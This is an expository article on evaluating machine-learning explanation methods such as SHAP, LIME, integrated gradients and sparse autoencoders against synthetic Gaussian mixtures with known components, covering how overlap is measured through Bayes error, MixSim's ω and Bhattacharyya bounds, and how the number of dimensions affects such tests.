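# Testing Explanation Methods on Synthetic Mixtures with Known Components and Overlap

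## Why explanations are tested on data with a known answer

An explanation method describes what a machine-learning model uses to make its predictions, or what structure its data or internal activity has. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. These descriptions are hard to check because real data almost never come with a record of the right explanation. Some researchers therefore generate artificial data from a rule they choose, train a model on the data, and score the explanation against the rule. Mixture distributions, in which every data point comes from one of several groups that may overlap, suit this purpose well because the tester can set the number, shape and overlap of the groups exactly.

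### Disagreement between methods

People who use explanation methods at work often find that two methods give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

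The same researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal-risk scores with seven features per defendant, they trained a neural network and compared the methods in pairs. Ten of the fifteen pairs produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, they compared the 11 words that each method scored highest, and for most pairs fewer than a tenth of those words held the same rank in both lists. On images, two methods that score patches had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two that score single pixels had one of 0.001. In a separate user study, 86% of the responses about how to resolve a conflict showed that users either followed an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The data could not help these users much, because COMPAS records a risk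 label for each defendant but not which features a network should use, or did use, to predict it.

### What the methods compute

The methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare against, and how large a neighbourhood counts as local.

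The simplest attribution is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score that an image classifier gives to a class and differentiated it with respect to every pixel. Close to the image in question the classifier behaves roughly like a linear function with those derivatives as weights, so a large derivative marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. The derivative can also vanish where a feature plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat beyond x = 1, and the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (a black image, say). It averages the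 gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so x receives a score of 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME switches off random subsets of the input's parts, such as words in a text or patches in an image, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It weights a copy at distance D from the original by exp(−D²/σ²), then fits a linear model with a limited number of nonzero coefficients to the recorded outputs, and these coefficients are the explanation.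 The stated aim is local fidelity, meaning that the linear model should behave like the original model near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no such linear model if the original is highly nonlinear even near the input.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation the features are the players. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the subset S are known. The score of feature i is the rise in v when i joins, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive:

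φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that meet three conditions. The scores and a base value must sum to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Their method, SHAP, defines v(S), the value of a set S of known features, as the average output over inputs that share those features' values. This average is hard to estimate from data, so a common shortcut treats the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the shortcut agrees with the exact definition only when the features are independent. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, computes the scores with a weighted linear regression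 much like LIME's, but with different weights.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explain the activations of a neural network, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. They rest on the superposition hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using few at a time. An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers zⱼ, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds x approximately as x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where the dⱼ are learned directions. Standard training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so a larger λ gives a sparser list but a worse reconstruction. Researchers then treat each direction as a candidate feature.

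Two training runs of the same SAE method can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched features between runs. In SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run.

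### Why fidelity to the output does not settle it

Two attributions can both account for a model's output and still disagree, as a two-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follow the straight line between these points. Along it x₁ is always the smaller value, so the output changes only with x₁, which gets a score of 1 while x₂ gets 0. The Shapley calculation raises one feature at a time and averages over both orders. The feature raised second gets credit for the whole increase, so each feature averages ½. Both sets of scores add up to 1, the change in the output, so checking the sum cannot show which attribution is better. The function is fully known, so the open question is what a score should mean, and a tester has to decide that before evaluating any explanation.

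Other checks delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output drops. A large drop may mean that those features mattered, or only that the altered input is unlike anything the model saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors due to the altered data, the model and the attribution method. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) raise a related problem with fidelity scores. These scores measure how well an explanation reproduces the output, but not whether it reflects the decision process behind that output, so explanations that contradict each other can score about the same.

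Recent experiments show that attributions can differ even when predictions agree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how a numerical feature, age, entered the model. The predicted class flipped in only 0.8 to 5.8% of the 120 held-out cases, but a large majority of cases received a materially different SHAP attribution. LIME and KernelSHAP both draw random copies and give slightly different scores when rerun, so part of any such shift is sampling noise, which the researchers measured separately. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that different models can also agree in their predictions but differ in their attributions.

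*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between two explanation methods cannot by itself establish that either is faithful to the model. Two methods that share an assumption can share the error it causes.

A known answer can also show what kind of failure has occurred. An SAE feature that doesn't reappear in a second run might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found an example of the second case in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using a synthetic model with known features. SAEs could recover the low-dimensional subspace that held the planted features, but the individual directions within it varied from run to run.

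### Mixture distributions

A mixture distribution picks one of K components at random, with fixed probabilities, and draws a point from it. Its density is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x)

where pₖ is the density of component k and πₖ is its weight, the probability of picking it. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. In most of the tests the components are Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance.

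Someone who sees only the point x does not know which component produced it, but Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. This is the responsibility of component k for x:

rₖ(x) = πₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

In this one-dimensional example, two components both have standard deviation 1. Component A has mean 0 and weight 0.7, and component B has mean 3 and weight 0.3. At x = 2, the density of A is 0.054 and that of B is 0.242. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.038 and 0.073, which sum to 0.110, so A's responsibility is 0.038 / 0.110, or about 0.34. The table repeats the calculation at other points.

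| x | 0.7 × density of A | 0.3 × density of B | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.342 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Halfway between the means, at x = 1.5, the two densities are equal, so the point's position gives no information about which component it came from, and the responsibilities equal the mixture weights. The responsibilities become equal to each other a little further on, at x ≈ 1.78, because A is the more common component.

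The mixture can be used to test explanations by training a classifier to predict which component each point came from and giving each point a second feature. Both components draw this feature from the same Gaussian, independently of the first feature, x, so its density is the same factor in every term of Bayes' rule and cancels. The log odds of A against B are then 5.35 − 3x whatever the second feature's value, and the best possible classifier uses only x. If a trained model matches that classifier, an attribution that gives the second feature a sizeable score is wrong, and the tester can tell without comparing it with another method's.

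### What the tester sets and what the test measures

In a mixture, the tester chooses the sample size, the number of components, and their weights and shapes. The tester also chooses the number of measured features and the number of directions in which each component varies, which can be far smaller. Moving the component means closer together or farther apart changes the overlap, which is usually stated as a probability of misclassification. Finally, the tester decides whether the label is the component itself, as above, or a function of the features. That function can be the same everywhere or change from one component to the next.

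The tester varies one setting, such as overlap or dimension, while holding everything else fixed. At each value, the tester trains a model, runs the explanation method and records a recovery score, which measures how closely the explanation matches what was planted in the data. Plotting the score against the setting can show whether a method fails and where it begins to fail.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a software library built on this plan. The library draws features from Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians or multinomial distributions, and computes labels with linear, piecewise or smoothly nonlinear rules. In the linear experiments with d features, the weights are 0, 1, 2, …, d − 1, so one feature is irrelevant by construction and the others have a known order of importance. One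 parameter, ρ, sets the correlation between every pair of features.

Known distributions also help in testing SHAP. Its exact definition requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, which can only be estimated on real data. For a Gaussian, this conditional distribution has a formula. For a mixture of Gaussians, it is another mixture, whose new weights are the responsibilities computed from the known features alone. The tester can therefore calculate reference Shapley values and compare a method's output with them directly, although the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so the calculation soon becomes slow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approach involves a trade-off between realistic data and an available ground truth.

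"Ground truth" can mean data truth or model truth. Data truth is the explanation that follows from how the tester generated the data. Model truth is the explanation that follows from what the trained model computes, which may differ from data truth if the model has learned a different rule.

### Origin of the practice

Testing methods on data with a known answer is older than explainable AI. Statisticians who compare clustering algorithms have long simulated groups of points, hidden the group labels and checked how many points each algorithm assigned to the right group. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues credit Paulo Cortez and Mark Embrechts with one of the first such tests for explanations, in 2013. Cortez and Embrechts generated labels from a function with chosen weights, which served as the true importance of the features. Synthetic benchmarks became more common from about 2018, when Jianbo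 Chen and colleagues published labelling functions that XAI-Bench later adapted. Researchers who study SAEs use known directions instead of known labels. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation a sum of about 20 of them. Each point therefore combines many known features, whereas a point in a Gaussian mixture comes from a single component.

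In 2020, testing explanations on data with a known answer was still unusual. Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, listed the evaluation methods then in use and found none that relied on such data. They wrote equations for loan decisions and for the energy use of household travel, generated three data sets from them, and compared LIME's coefficients with coefficients fitted to the true equations. On the largest set, with 2.6 million cases in ten classes, their network reached only 82% accuracy. They attributed this to unintended overlap between the classes in the generated data, and gave LIME only cases that the network had classified correctly. In a synthetic mixture, the tester can choose the amount of overlap in advance.

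## Setting how much the components overlap

Overlap limits how accurate any classifier can be. Amiri and colleagues' network reached 82% accuracy, which would be poor if 99% were possible but excellent if the limit were 83%. For a synthetic mixture, the tester can calculate this limit before training a classifier. Researchers use several measures of overlap, which give different numbers for the same mixture.

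### The Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a distribution. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, define it as the error rate of the rule that always picks the most probable label. When the label is the component itself, the rule picks the component with the highest responsibility, and its chance of being wrong at a point x is 1 − maxₖ rₖ(x). Averaging over the mixture gives

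Bayes error = ∫ p(x) [1 − maxₖ rₖ(x)] dx

In the earlier example with components A and B, the best guess at x = 2 is B, which is wrong 34% of the time. With two components, the integral equals ∫ min(π₁p₁(x), π₂p₂(x)) dx, the area that lies under both weighted density curves.

This is the measure to report when comparing a trained model's accuracy with the best possible accuracy. It applies directly only when the model predicts which component a point came from. If the label is a fixed function of the features, a perfect classifier makes no errors however much the components overlap, and the formula describes only how hard it is to identify a point's component.

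### Two components with the same covariance

For two Gaussian components with equal weights and the same covariance matrix Σ, the Bayes error depends on one number, the Mahalanobis distance between the means:

Δ = √[(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁)]

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance between two components is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation. In more dimensions, the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences between the means along directions in which the components vary little.

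The best classifier compares the two densities. Their logarithms contain the same quadratic term in x, which cancels, so the log ratio is linear:

L(x) = log [p₂(x) / p₁(x)] = (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2]

The classifier picks component 2 when L(x) is positive. For points from component 1, L is a linear function of a Gaussian and so is itself Gaussian. Putting x = μ₁ gives its mean, −Δ²/2, and its variance is (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Σ Σ⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) = Δ². The probability that L is positive, and the classifier wrong, is therefore Φ(−(Δ²/2)/Δ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Component 2 has the same error rate by symmetry, so

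Bayes error = Φ(−Δ/2)

A tester can also run the formula backwards. A Bayes error of 10% requires Δ = −2Φ⁻¹(0.10), or about 2.56.

Unequal weights move the boundary towards the rarer component. The best classifier then assigns a point from component 1 to component 2 with probability Φ(−Δ/2 + log(π₂/π₁)/Δ), and swapping the indices gives the other error rate. In the earlier example, A has weight 0.7, B has weight 0.3 and Δ is 3. The best classifier misclassifies 3.7% of A's points and 11.2% of B's, so the Bayes error is 6.0%, compared with 6.7% for equal weights.

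### Pairwise overlap and the Bhattacharyya coefficient

A single error rate does not show which components the classifier confuses. Maitra and Melnykov (2010), in *Simulating Data to Study Performance of Finite Mixture Modeling and Clustering Algorithms*, therefore measured overlap separately for every pair. Their misclassification probability ωⱼ|ᵢ is the chance that a point from component i has a higher weighted density under component j:

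ωⱼ|ᵢ = Pr[πᵢ pᵢ(X) < πⱼ pⱼ(X)], with X drawn from component i

The overlap of a pair of components is the sum of its two misclassification probabilities, ωᵢⱼ = ωⱼ|ᵢ + ωᵢ|ⱼ. *MixSim* (Melnykov, Chen and Maitra, 2012) describes an R package that computes this measure and generates mixtures with a chosen amount of overlap. For equal weights and covariances, ωᵢⱼ is 2Φ(−Δ/2), twice the Bayes error, so two components at Δ = 4 have a Bayes error of about 0.023 and an overlap of about 0.046. With unequal weights the factor is no longer two. In the example with A and B, the overlap is 0.037 + 0.112 = 0.149, about two and a half times the Bayes error, because the sum gives the rare component's error rate the same weight as the common one's. Pairwise overlap is most useful with three or more components, where the full table of ωⱼ|ᵢ shows which components are confused with which.

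The Bhattacharyya coefficient, ρ = ∫ √[p₁(x) p₂(x)] dx, runs from 0 for components that share no region to 1 for identical ones. It leads to a bound on the Bayes error because the smaller of two positive numbers never exceeds their geometric mean. As Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, explains, applying this inequality at every x gives

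Bayes error ≤ √(π₁π₂) ρ

The coefficient is useful because it has a formula for any two Gaussians, even when their covariances differ. With Σ̄ = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2 and δ = μ₂ − μ₁,

ρ = |Σ₁|^¼ |Σ₂|^¼ / |Σ̄|^½ × exp(−δᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ δ / 8)

(Nielsen's printed version omits the inverse on the averaged matrix in the exponent.) A tester who only needs to be sure that two components overlap by less than some amount can use the bound and avoid numerical integration. Herman Chernoff's tighter version replaces the geometric mean with a^α b^(1−α) and uses the α between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest bound. When the weights and covariances are equal, the best α is ½, so the two bounds are the same. The table gives all the measures for that case.

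| Δ | Bayes error | MixSim's ω | Bhattacharyya coefficient | Bhattacharyya bound on the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.617 | 0.882 | 44.1% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.317 | 0.607 | 30.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.134 | 0.325 | 16.2% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.046 | 0.135 | 6.8% |

The bound gets looser as the components separate, from about 1.4 times the true error at Δ = 1 to about three times at Δ = 4.

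### What "5% overlap" can mean

"5% overlap" in a paper may mean a Bayes error of 5%, which for equal weights and covariances puts the means 3.29 units apart. If it means ω = 0.05, the distance is 3.92 and the Bayes error is only 2.5%. A Bhattacharyya coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a distance of 4.90 and a Bayes error of 0.7%. The number could also be an average over many pairs, which would not determine the distance between any two components.

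Verbal labels are even less reliable. *Benchmarking distance-based partitioning methods for mixed-type data* (2022) uses MixSim with average overlaps from 0.001 to 0.02, and calls the lowest "very small" and the highest "very high". *A simulation study of cluster search algorithms* (2024) uses the same package with averages of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, two of which are above that "very high" level. *Bayesian Analysis Using a Constrained Mixture of Normal-Inverse-Gamma Models* (2026) describes three equally weighted components with means −2, 0 and 2 and variance 0.25 as having "no overlap". Their standard deviation is 0.5, so neighbouring components are at Δ = 4. The average ω over the three pairs is 0.030, which is also above the 2022 paper's "very high" level, and even the best possible classifier gets about 3% of the points wrong. A tester can avoid this confusion by reporting the overlap formula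 and the Bayes error along with the overlap value.

### Unequal covariances and more than two components

When the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved. In one dimension, this can mean two boundary points instead of one. Suppose two equally common components have means 0 and 2 and standard deviations 1 and 3. The best classifier assigns everything between −1.99 and 1.49 to the narrow component and everything else to the wide one. It misclassifies 9.1% of the narrow component's points and 34.1% of the wide one's, so the Bayes error is 21.6% and ω is 0.432. A common shortcut is to average the two variances and use the equal-covariance formula. Here that gives Δ = 2/√5 = 0.89 and an error of 32.7%, about 1.5 times the true value.

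Das and Geisler (2020) show in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* that, in one dimension, this shortcut always underestimates how separable two components with unequal variances are. The shortfall can approach 30% even when the means are far apart, and it is larger when they are close. If the means coincide, the shortcut gives Δ = 0, although a classifier can still do better than chance by using the difference in spread.

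For two Gaussians in many dimensions, the error rate has no simple formula but is easy to compute. The log ratio of the densities is a quadratic function of a Gaussian vector. A change of coordinates turns it into a weighted sum of independent squared Gaussian variables, possibly with an unsquared Gaussian term added. The error rate is the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of a threshold, which is a one-dimensional integral however many features there are. MixSim evaluates it with an algorithm that Robert Davies published in 1980, and Das and Geisler offer software for the same calculation. They also propose converting the Bayes error e, computed with equal weights, into −2Φ⁻¹(e), the Mahalanobis distance at which two equal-covariance components would have that error. This distance lets a tester compare mixtures whose components have different shapes. The components with standard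 deviations 1 and 3 have an equivalent distance of 1.57.

With three or more components, there is no closed form for the Bayes error, even if all covariances are equal. When they are equal, flat surfaces bound each component's region, and Theisen and colleagues integrate over such regions with a method that agreed closely with the exact formula in a two-component test with 784 dimensions. They needed it for normalizing flows, neural networks that can turn Gaussian components into realistic images without changing the Bayes error. They knew of no efficient method for curved boundaries, but Das and Geisler's ray-tracing method can handle them. It rescales a component so that it spreads equally in all directions, sends rays out from its centre and finds where each ray crosses a boundary. A known formula gives the probability along the parts of each ray that lie in the wrong region, and averaging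 this over all directions gives the component's error rate. The method uses a regular grid of directions in up to four dimensions and random directions in higher dimensions.

Simulation is often enough to estimate the best classifier's error rate. The tester draws a large sample from the mixture, computes the responsibilities at each point and averages 1 − maxₖ rₖ(x). Counting the classifier's mistakes gives the same answer on average but with more noise. With a million points and a true error of 2.3%, even the count has a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points. Das and Geisler warn that simulation becomes unreliable for very small overlaps, since a sample of a million will contain about one mistake if the error rate is one in a million.

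The pairwise probabilities also bound the overall error. The best classifier misclassifies a point from component i whenever another component has a higher weighted density there. The error rate for component i is therefore at least the largest ωⱼ|ᵢ and at most the sum of ωⱼ|ᵢ over all other components j.

Non-Gaussian components usually need simulation too. *Skewed Distributions or Transformations* (2020) describes a procedure that estimates a density for each group, simulates points from each density, and assigns every point to the group with the highest weighted density. The proportions of points assigned to the wrong groups estimate the pairwise misclassification probabilities.

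### How MixSim reaches a target overlap

A MixSim user specifies the number of components K, the number of features p, and a target for either the average or the largest pairwise overlap. The package then searches in three steps for a mixture with the target overlap.

1. It draws the mean of each component uniformly from a box, and each covariance matrix from a Wishart distribution with p + 1 degrees of freedom. The Wishart is a standard distribution over covariance matrices, and so few degrees of freedom make the components vary widely in direction and elongation. The weights can be equal or random above a chosen minimum. MixSim then checks whether the draw can reach the target at all, and starts again if it cannot.
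2. It computes ωᵢⱼ for all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and takes their average or maximum. If this is close enough to the target, the search is over.
3. Otherwise it multiplies every covariance matrix by the same constant c and looks for the value of c that meets the target. It first tries powers of 2 until it has one value that is too small and one that is too large, then narrows the interval with a root-finding routine.

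The check in the first step is necessary because inflating the components does not always make them indistinguishable. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, a very large c makes the gap between the means negligible, but one component is still three times as wide as the other, so the overlap approaches 0.52 and goes no higher. If all covariances are equal, the overlap of each pair approaches 1 as c grows.

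Melnykov and colleagues give an example that a reader can check by hand. They ask for two spherical components of equal size in four dimensions with ω = 0.05, and the package draws means that are 10.35 apart. An overlap of 0.05 requires Δ = 3.92, so the standard deviation must be 10.35/3.92, or about 2.64. The reported misclassification probability is 0.025 in each direction, as the formula predicts.

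When the components have unequal covariances, the overlap does not always increase as c increases. This is rare, and Melnykov and colleagues recommend discarding any such mixture and drawing another.

Users can also set both the average and the largest overlap. MixSim then runs the three steps for the largest overlap and holds fixed the covariances of the pair that produced it. It rescales the remaining components to meet the average without letting any pair exceed the maximum, and redraws everything if it can't.

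If the tester calls MixSim afresh at every overlap level, each call may draw new means and shapes, so a change in the recovery score could come from the geometry rather than the overlap. The tester can instead draw one mixture, rescale its covariances by a series of constants, and compute the overlap at each scale with the package's function for existing mixtures. Repeating the series for several draws shows how much the geometry affects the score. Rescaling also changes the numerical range of the features, which can affect how a neural network trains, so the tester needs to standardise the features in the same way at every level.

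### The linear approximation in repliclust

*Natural Language-Based Synthetic Data Generation for Cluster Analysis* (Zellinger and Bühlmann, 2023) describes the Python package repliclust, which controls overlap by moving the components' centres while keeping their shapes fixed. The user sets a maximum and a minimum overlap. No two components may overlap by more than the maximum, and each component must overlap at least one other by at least the minimum. The package places the centres at random and then adjusts them by gradient descent until both conditions hold.

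Zellinger and Bühlmann first describe overlap as the irreducible error rate of a classifier with equal class probabilities, which would be the Bayes error. Their formal definition instead sets the overlap α to twice the larger of the two components' error rates, using the linear boundary that minimises this larger rate. This definition does not depend on the mixture weights and does not allow curved boundaries.

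To compute α for a given direction a, the package projects both components onto a. This leaves two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations s₁ = √(aᵀΣ₁a) and s₂ = √(aᵀΣ₂a), whose means are m = aᵀ(μ₂ − μ₁) apart. The larger error rate is smallest when the two rates are equal, so the threshold must lie the same number z of standard deviations from both means. That requires zs₁ + zs₂ = m, and therefore

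α = 2Φ(−m / (s₁ + s₂))

The harder part is finding the best direction. Nowakowska, Koronacki and Lipovetsky (2014), in *Tractable Measure of Component Overlap for Gaussian Mixture Models*, describe an exact method due to Theodore Anderson and Raghu Raj Bahadur. The best direction always has the form (t₁Σ₁ + t₂Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁), and the method adjusts t₁, with t₂ = 1 − t₁, until the two error rates match. Each attempt requires inverting a matrix. To save time, repliclust sets both weights to ½ and uses

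a = [(Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2]⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁)

In a simulation with 900 pairs of Gaussian components, Zellinger and Bühlmann found that this typically came within 10% of the exact α. Using the line between the centres as the direction gave much larger errors.

Their theorem states that the approximation is exact when one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other, Σ₁ = λΣ₂. This is because t₁Σ₁ + t₂Σ₂ is then also a multiple of Σ₂, so every choice of t₁ and t₂ that could be optimal gives the same direction. The published proof instead relies on the claim that the maximum-likelihood boundary is linear whenever the covariances are proportional, but the boundary is linear only if they are equal.

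The theorem guarantees the exact overlap α for the best linear classifier, but it does not guarantee the Bayes error. In one dimension any two variances are proportional, so the theorem covers components with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations 1 and 3. Here z = 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5, which gives an error rate of 30.9% and α = 0.617. The best curved rule has an error rate of 21.6%, which is the Bayes error, and ω = 0.432. A neural network can learn the curved rule, so a tester who took α/2 for the Bayes error would conclude that the network had done better than is possible. With equal covariances and equal weights, α and ω are the same.

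### How an average can hide a confused pair

Two example mixtures each have three equally common components, A, B and C, with two features and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the balanced mixture, the means form a triangle with sides of 3.29, and every pair has ω = 0.10. In the lopsided mixture, the means of A, B and C are at (0, 0), (2.07, 0) and (1.04, 8). The average overlap is the same, but almost all of it is between A and B.

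| Mixture | ω for A and B | ω for A and C | ω for B and C | Average ω | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.8% |
| Lopsided | 0.30 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.10 | 10.0% |

The Bayes errors are also close, so neither summary shows the difference. In the lopsided mixture, the best classifier misclassifies 15% of the points from A and B and almost none from C. Only the first feature helps distinguish A from B, while the second separates C from both. If an explanation method failed on points where A and B overlap, good results on C could raise the average recovery score and hide the failure. Reporting scores for each component alongside the full table of pairwise overlaps would make the failure visible.

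Published designs can contain the same imbalance. *Error rate control for classification rules in multiclass mixture models* (2021) uses three equally common components with means (−1, 0), (0, D) and (1, 0). Increasing D is meant to make classification easier, but it moves only the second component away from the others. At the easiest setting, with D = 3 and variance 0.5, the first and third components have ω = 0.157, while the average over all pairs is 0.069. The imbalance also occurs in real data. Melnykov and colleagues fitted three Gaussians to the well-known iris flower measurements and found an average overlap of 0.016. The species Versicolor and Virginica had an overlap of 0.049, and Setosa was almost completely separate from both.

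The problem grows with the number of components, because the largest overlap can be as much as K(K − 1)/2 times the average. Ten components form 45 pairs, so an average of 0.02 could come from a single pair with ω = 0.90. If that pair had equal weights and covariances, its means would be only a quarter of a standard deviation apart. With equal weights, the Bayes error can also be as high as (K − 1)/2 times the average overlap, so at a fixed average of 0.05 this limit rises from 2.5% with two components to 22.5% with ten. Testers comparing mixtures with different numbers of components should therefore fix the largest overlap and report the Bayes error of each mixture.

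### Generators with an informal separation setting

Many generators have a setting that moves components apart but doesn't correspond to a particular error rate. One older measure, Sanjoy Dasgupta's c-separation, divides the distance between two means by √(pλ), where p is the number of features and λ is the largest variance of either component in any direction. Suppose both components have variance 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and their means are 5 apart. The c-separation is 0.71 whether the means differ along the first axis or the second. However, Δ is 1 and the Bayes error is 30.9% if they differ along the first axis, while Δ is 5 and the Bayes error is 0.6% if they differ along the second.

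The function make_classification in the Python library scikit-learn is convenient for testing explanations because the user can choose how many features are informative, redundant or noise. It places Gaussian clusters at the corners of a hypercube, whose size is set by the parameter class_sep. It also gives each cluster a random covariance, so two data sets with the same class_sep but different random seeds can have quite different Bayes errors. By default it assigns a random class to 1% of the points, which adds errors that greater separation cannot remove. Zellinger and Bühlmann note that scikit-learn's generators do not control the overall geometry of the data. The function returns the points and labels but not the covariance matrices, so a user who wants to know the overlap has to estimate it from the sample or rebuild the mixture from the source code.

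## Choosing the number of dimensions and samples

Adding features to a mixture usually changes how much its components overlap. Suppose two equally common components have independent features with standard deviation 1, and their means differ by 0.5 in every feature. With d features, the Mahalanobis distance between the means is Δ = √(d × 0.5²) = 0.5√d. The Bayes error, Φ(−Δ/2), is 40% with one feature, 16% with 16 and 2.3% with 64. If an explanation method recovers more of the planted structure at d = 64 than at d = 1, the cause could be the extra dimensions or the smaller overlap.

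### Holding the overlap fixed

To vary d alone, a tester can set the shift in each feature to Δ/√d. The last column of the table does this for Δ = 2, which keeps the Bayes error at 15.9% in every row.

| Features d | Δ with a shift of 0.5 | Bayes error with a shift of 0.5 | Shift that keeps Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 30.9% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.50 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.25 |
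| 256 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.125 |

If the components share a covariance matrix, the tester can reach a target Δ by computing the current Δ and multiplying the difference between the means by the ratio of the target Δ to the current one.

Rescaling shrinks each feature's true weight as the number of features grows. When the features are independent with variance 1, each feature's weight in the log odds equals its shift. At Δ = 2, that weight is 2 with one feature but only 0.25 with 64, so if a method's scores contain a fixed amount of random error, the true weights are harder to distinguish from zero. An experiment can avoid this by keeping the same informative features and adding only uninformative ones.

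The growth of Δ with √d also assumes that the features are independent within each component. If every pair of features has correlation ρ within each component, a shift of a in every feature gives Δ² = a²d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ), which never exceeds a²/ρ. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, 64 features give Δ = 0.98 and a Bayes error of 31%, compared with 2.3% for independent features.

Scatter plots are unreliable for judging overlap in many dimensions. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, used a mixture of 20 Gaussians with 100 features. The components seem to overlap in plots of random projections, but the closest two means are 3.62 apart and the features' standard deviations are only 0.22 to 0.61. Projecting onto a random direction reduces that distance to about 1/√100 of its length, or 0.36, which is less than a typical standard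 deviation. Across all 100 features, the distance gives a Δ of roughly 10.

### Informative, redundant and noise features

The effect of a new feature depends on its relation to the component and to the features already there.

| Added feature | Bayes error | Planted explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Informative: its mean differs between components, and its noise is independent of the other features | Falls | Spreads over more features |
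| Redundant: a copy or combination of existing features | Unchanged | No longer unique |
| Pure noise: the same distribution in every component, independent of the other features | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a score of zero for the new feature |

Redundant features cause the most trouble for scoring. Suppose the log odds are 2x₁ and the tester adds an exact copy, x₂ = x₁. The expressions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are then equal on every data point, so a model could use any of them, and the tester couldn't determine which from its accuracy. The tester can still score the total that an explanation assigns to the pair. The copy also makes the covariance matrix singular, so the tester has to compute Δ from the original features only.

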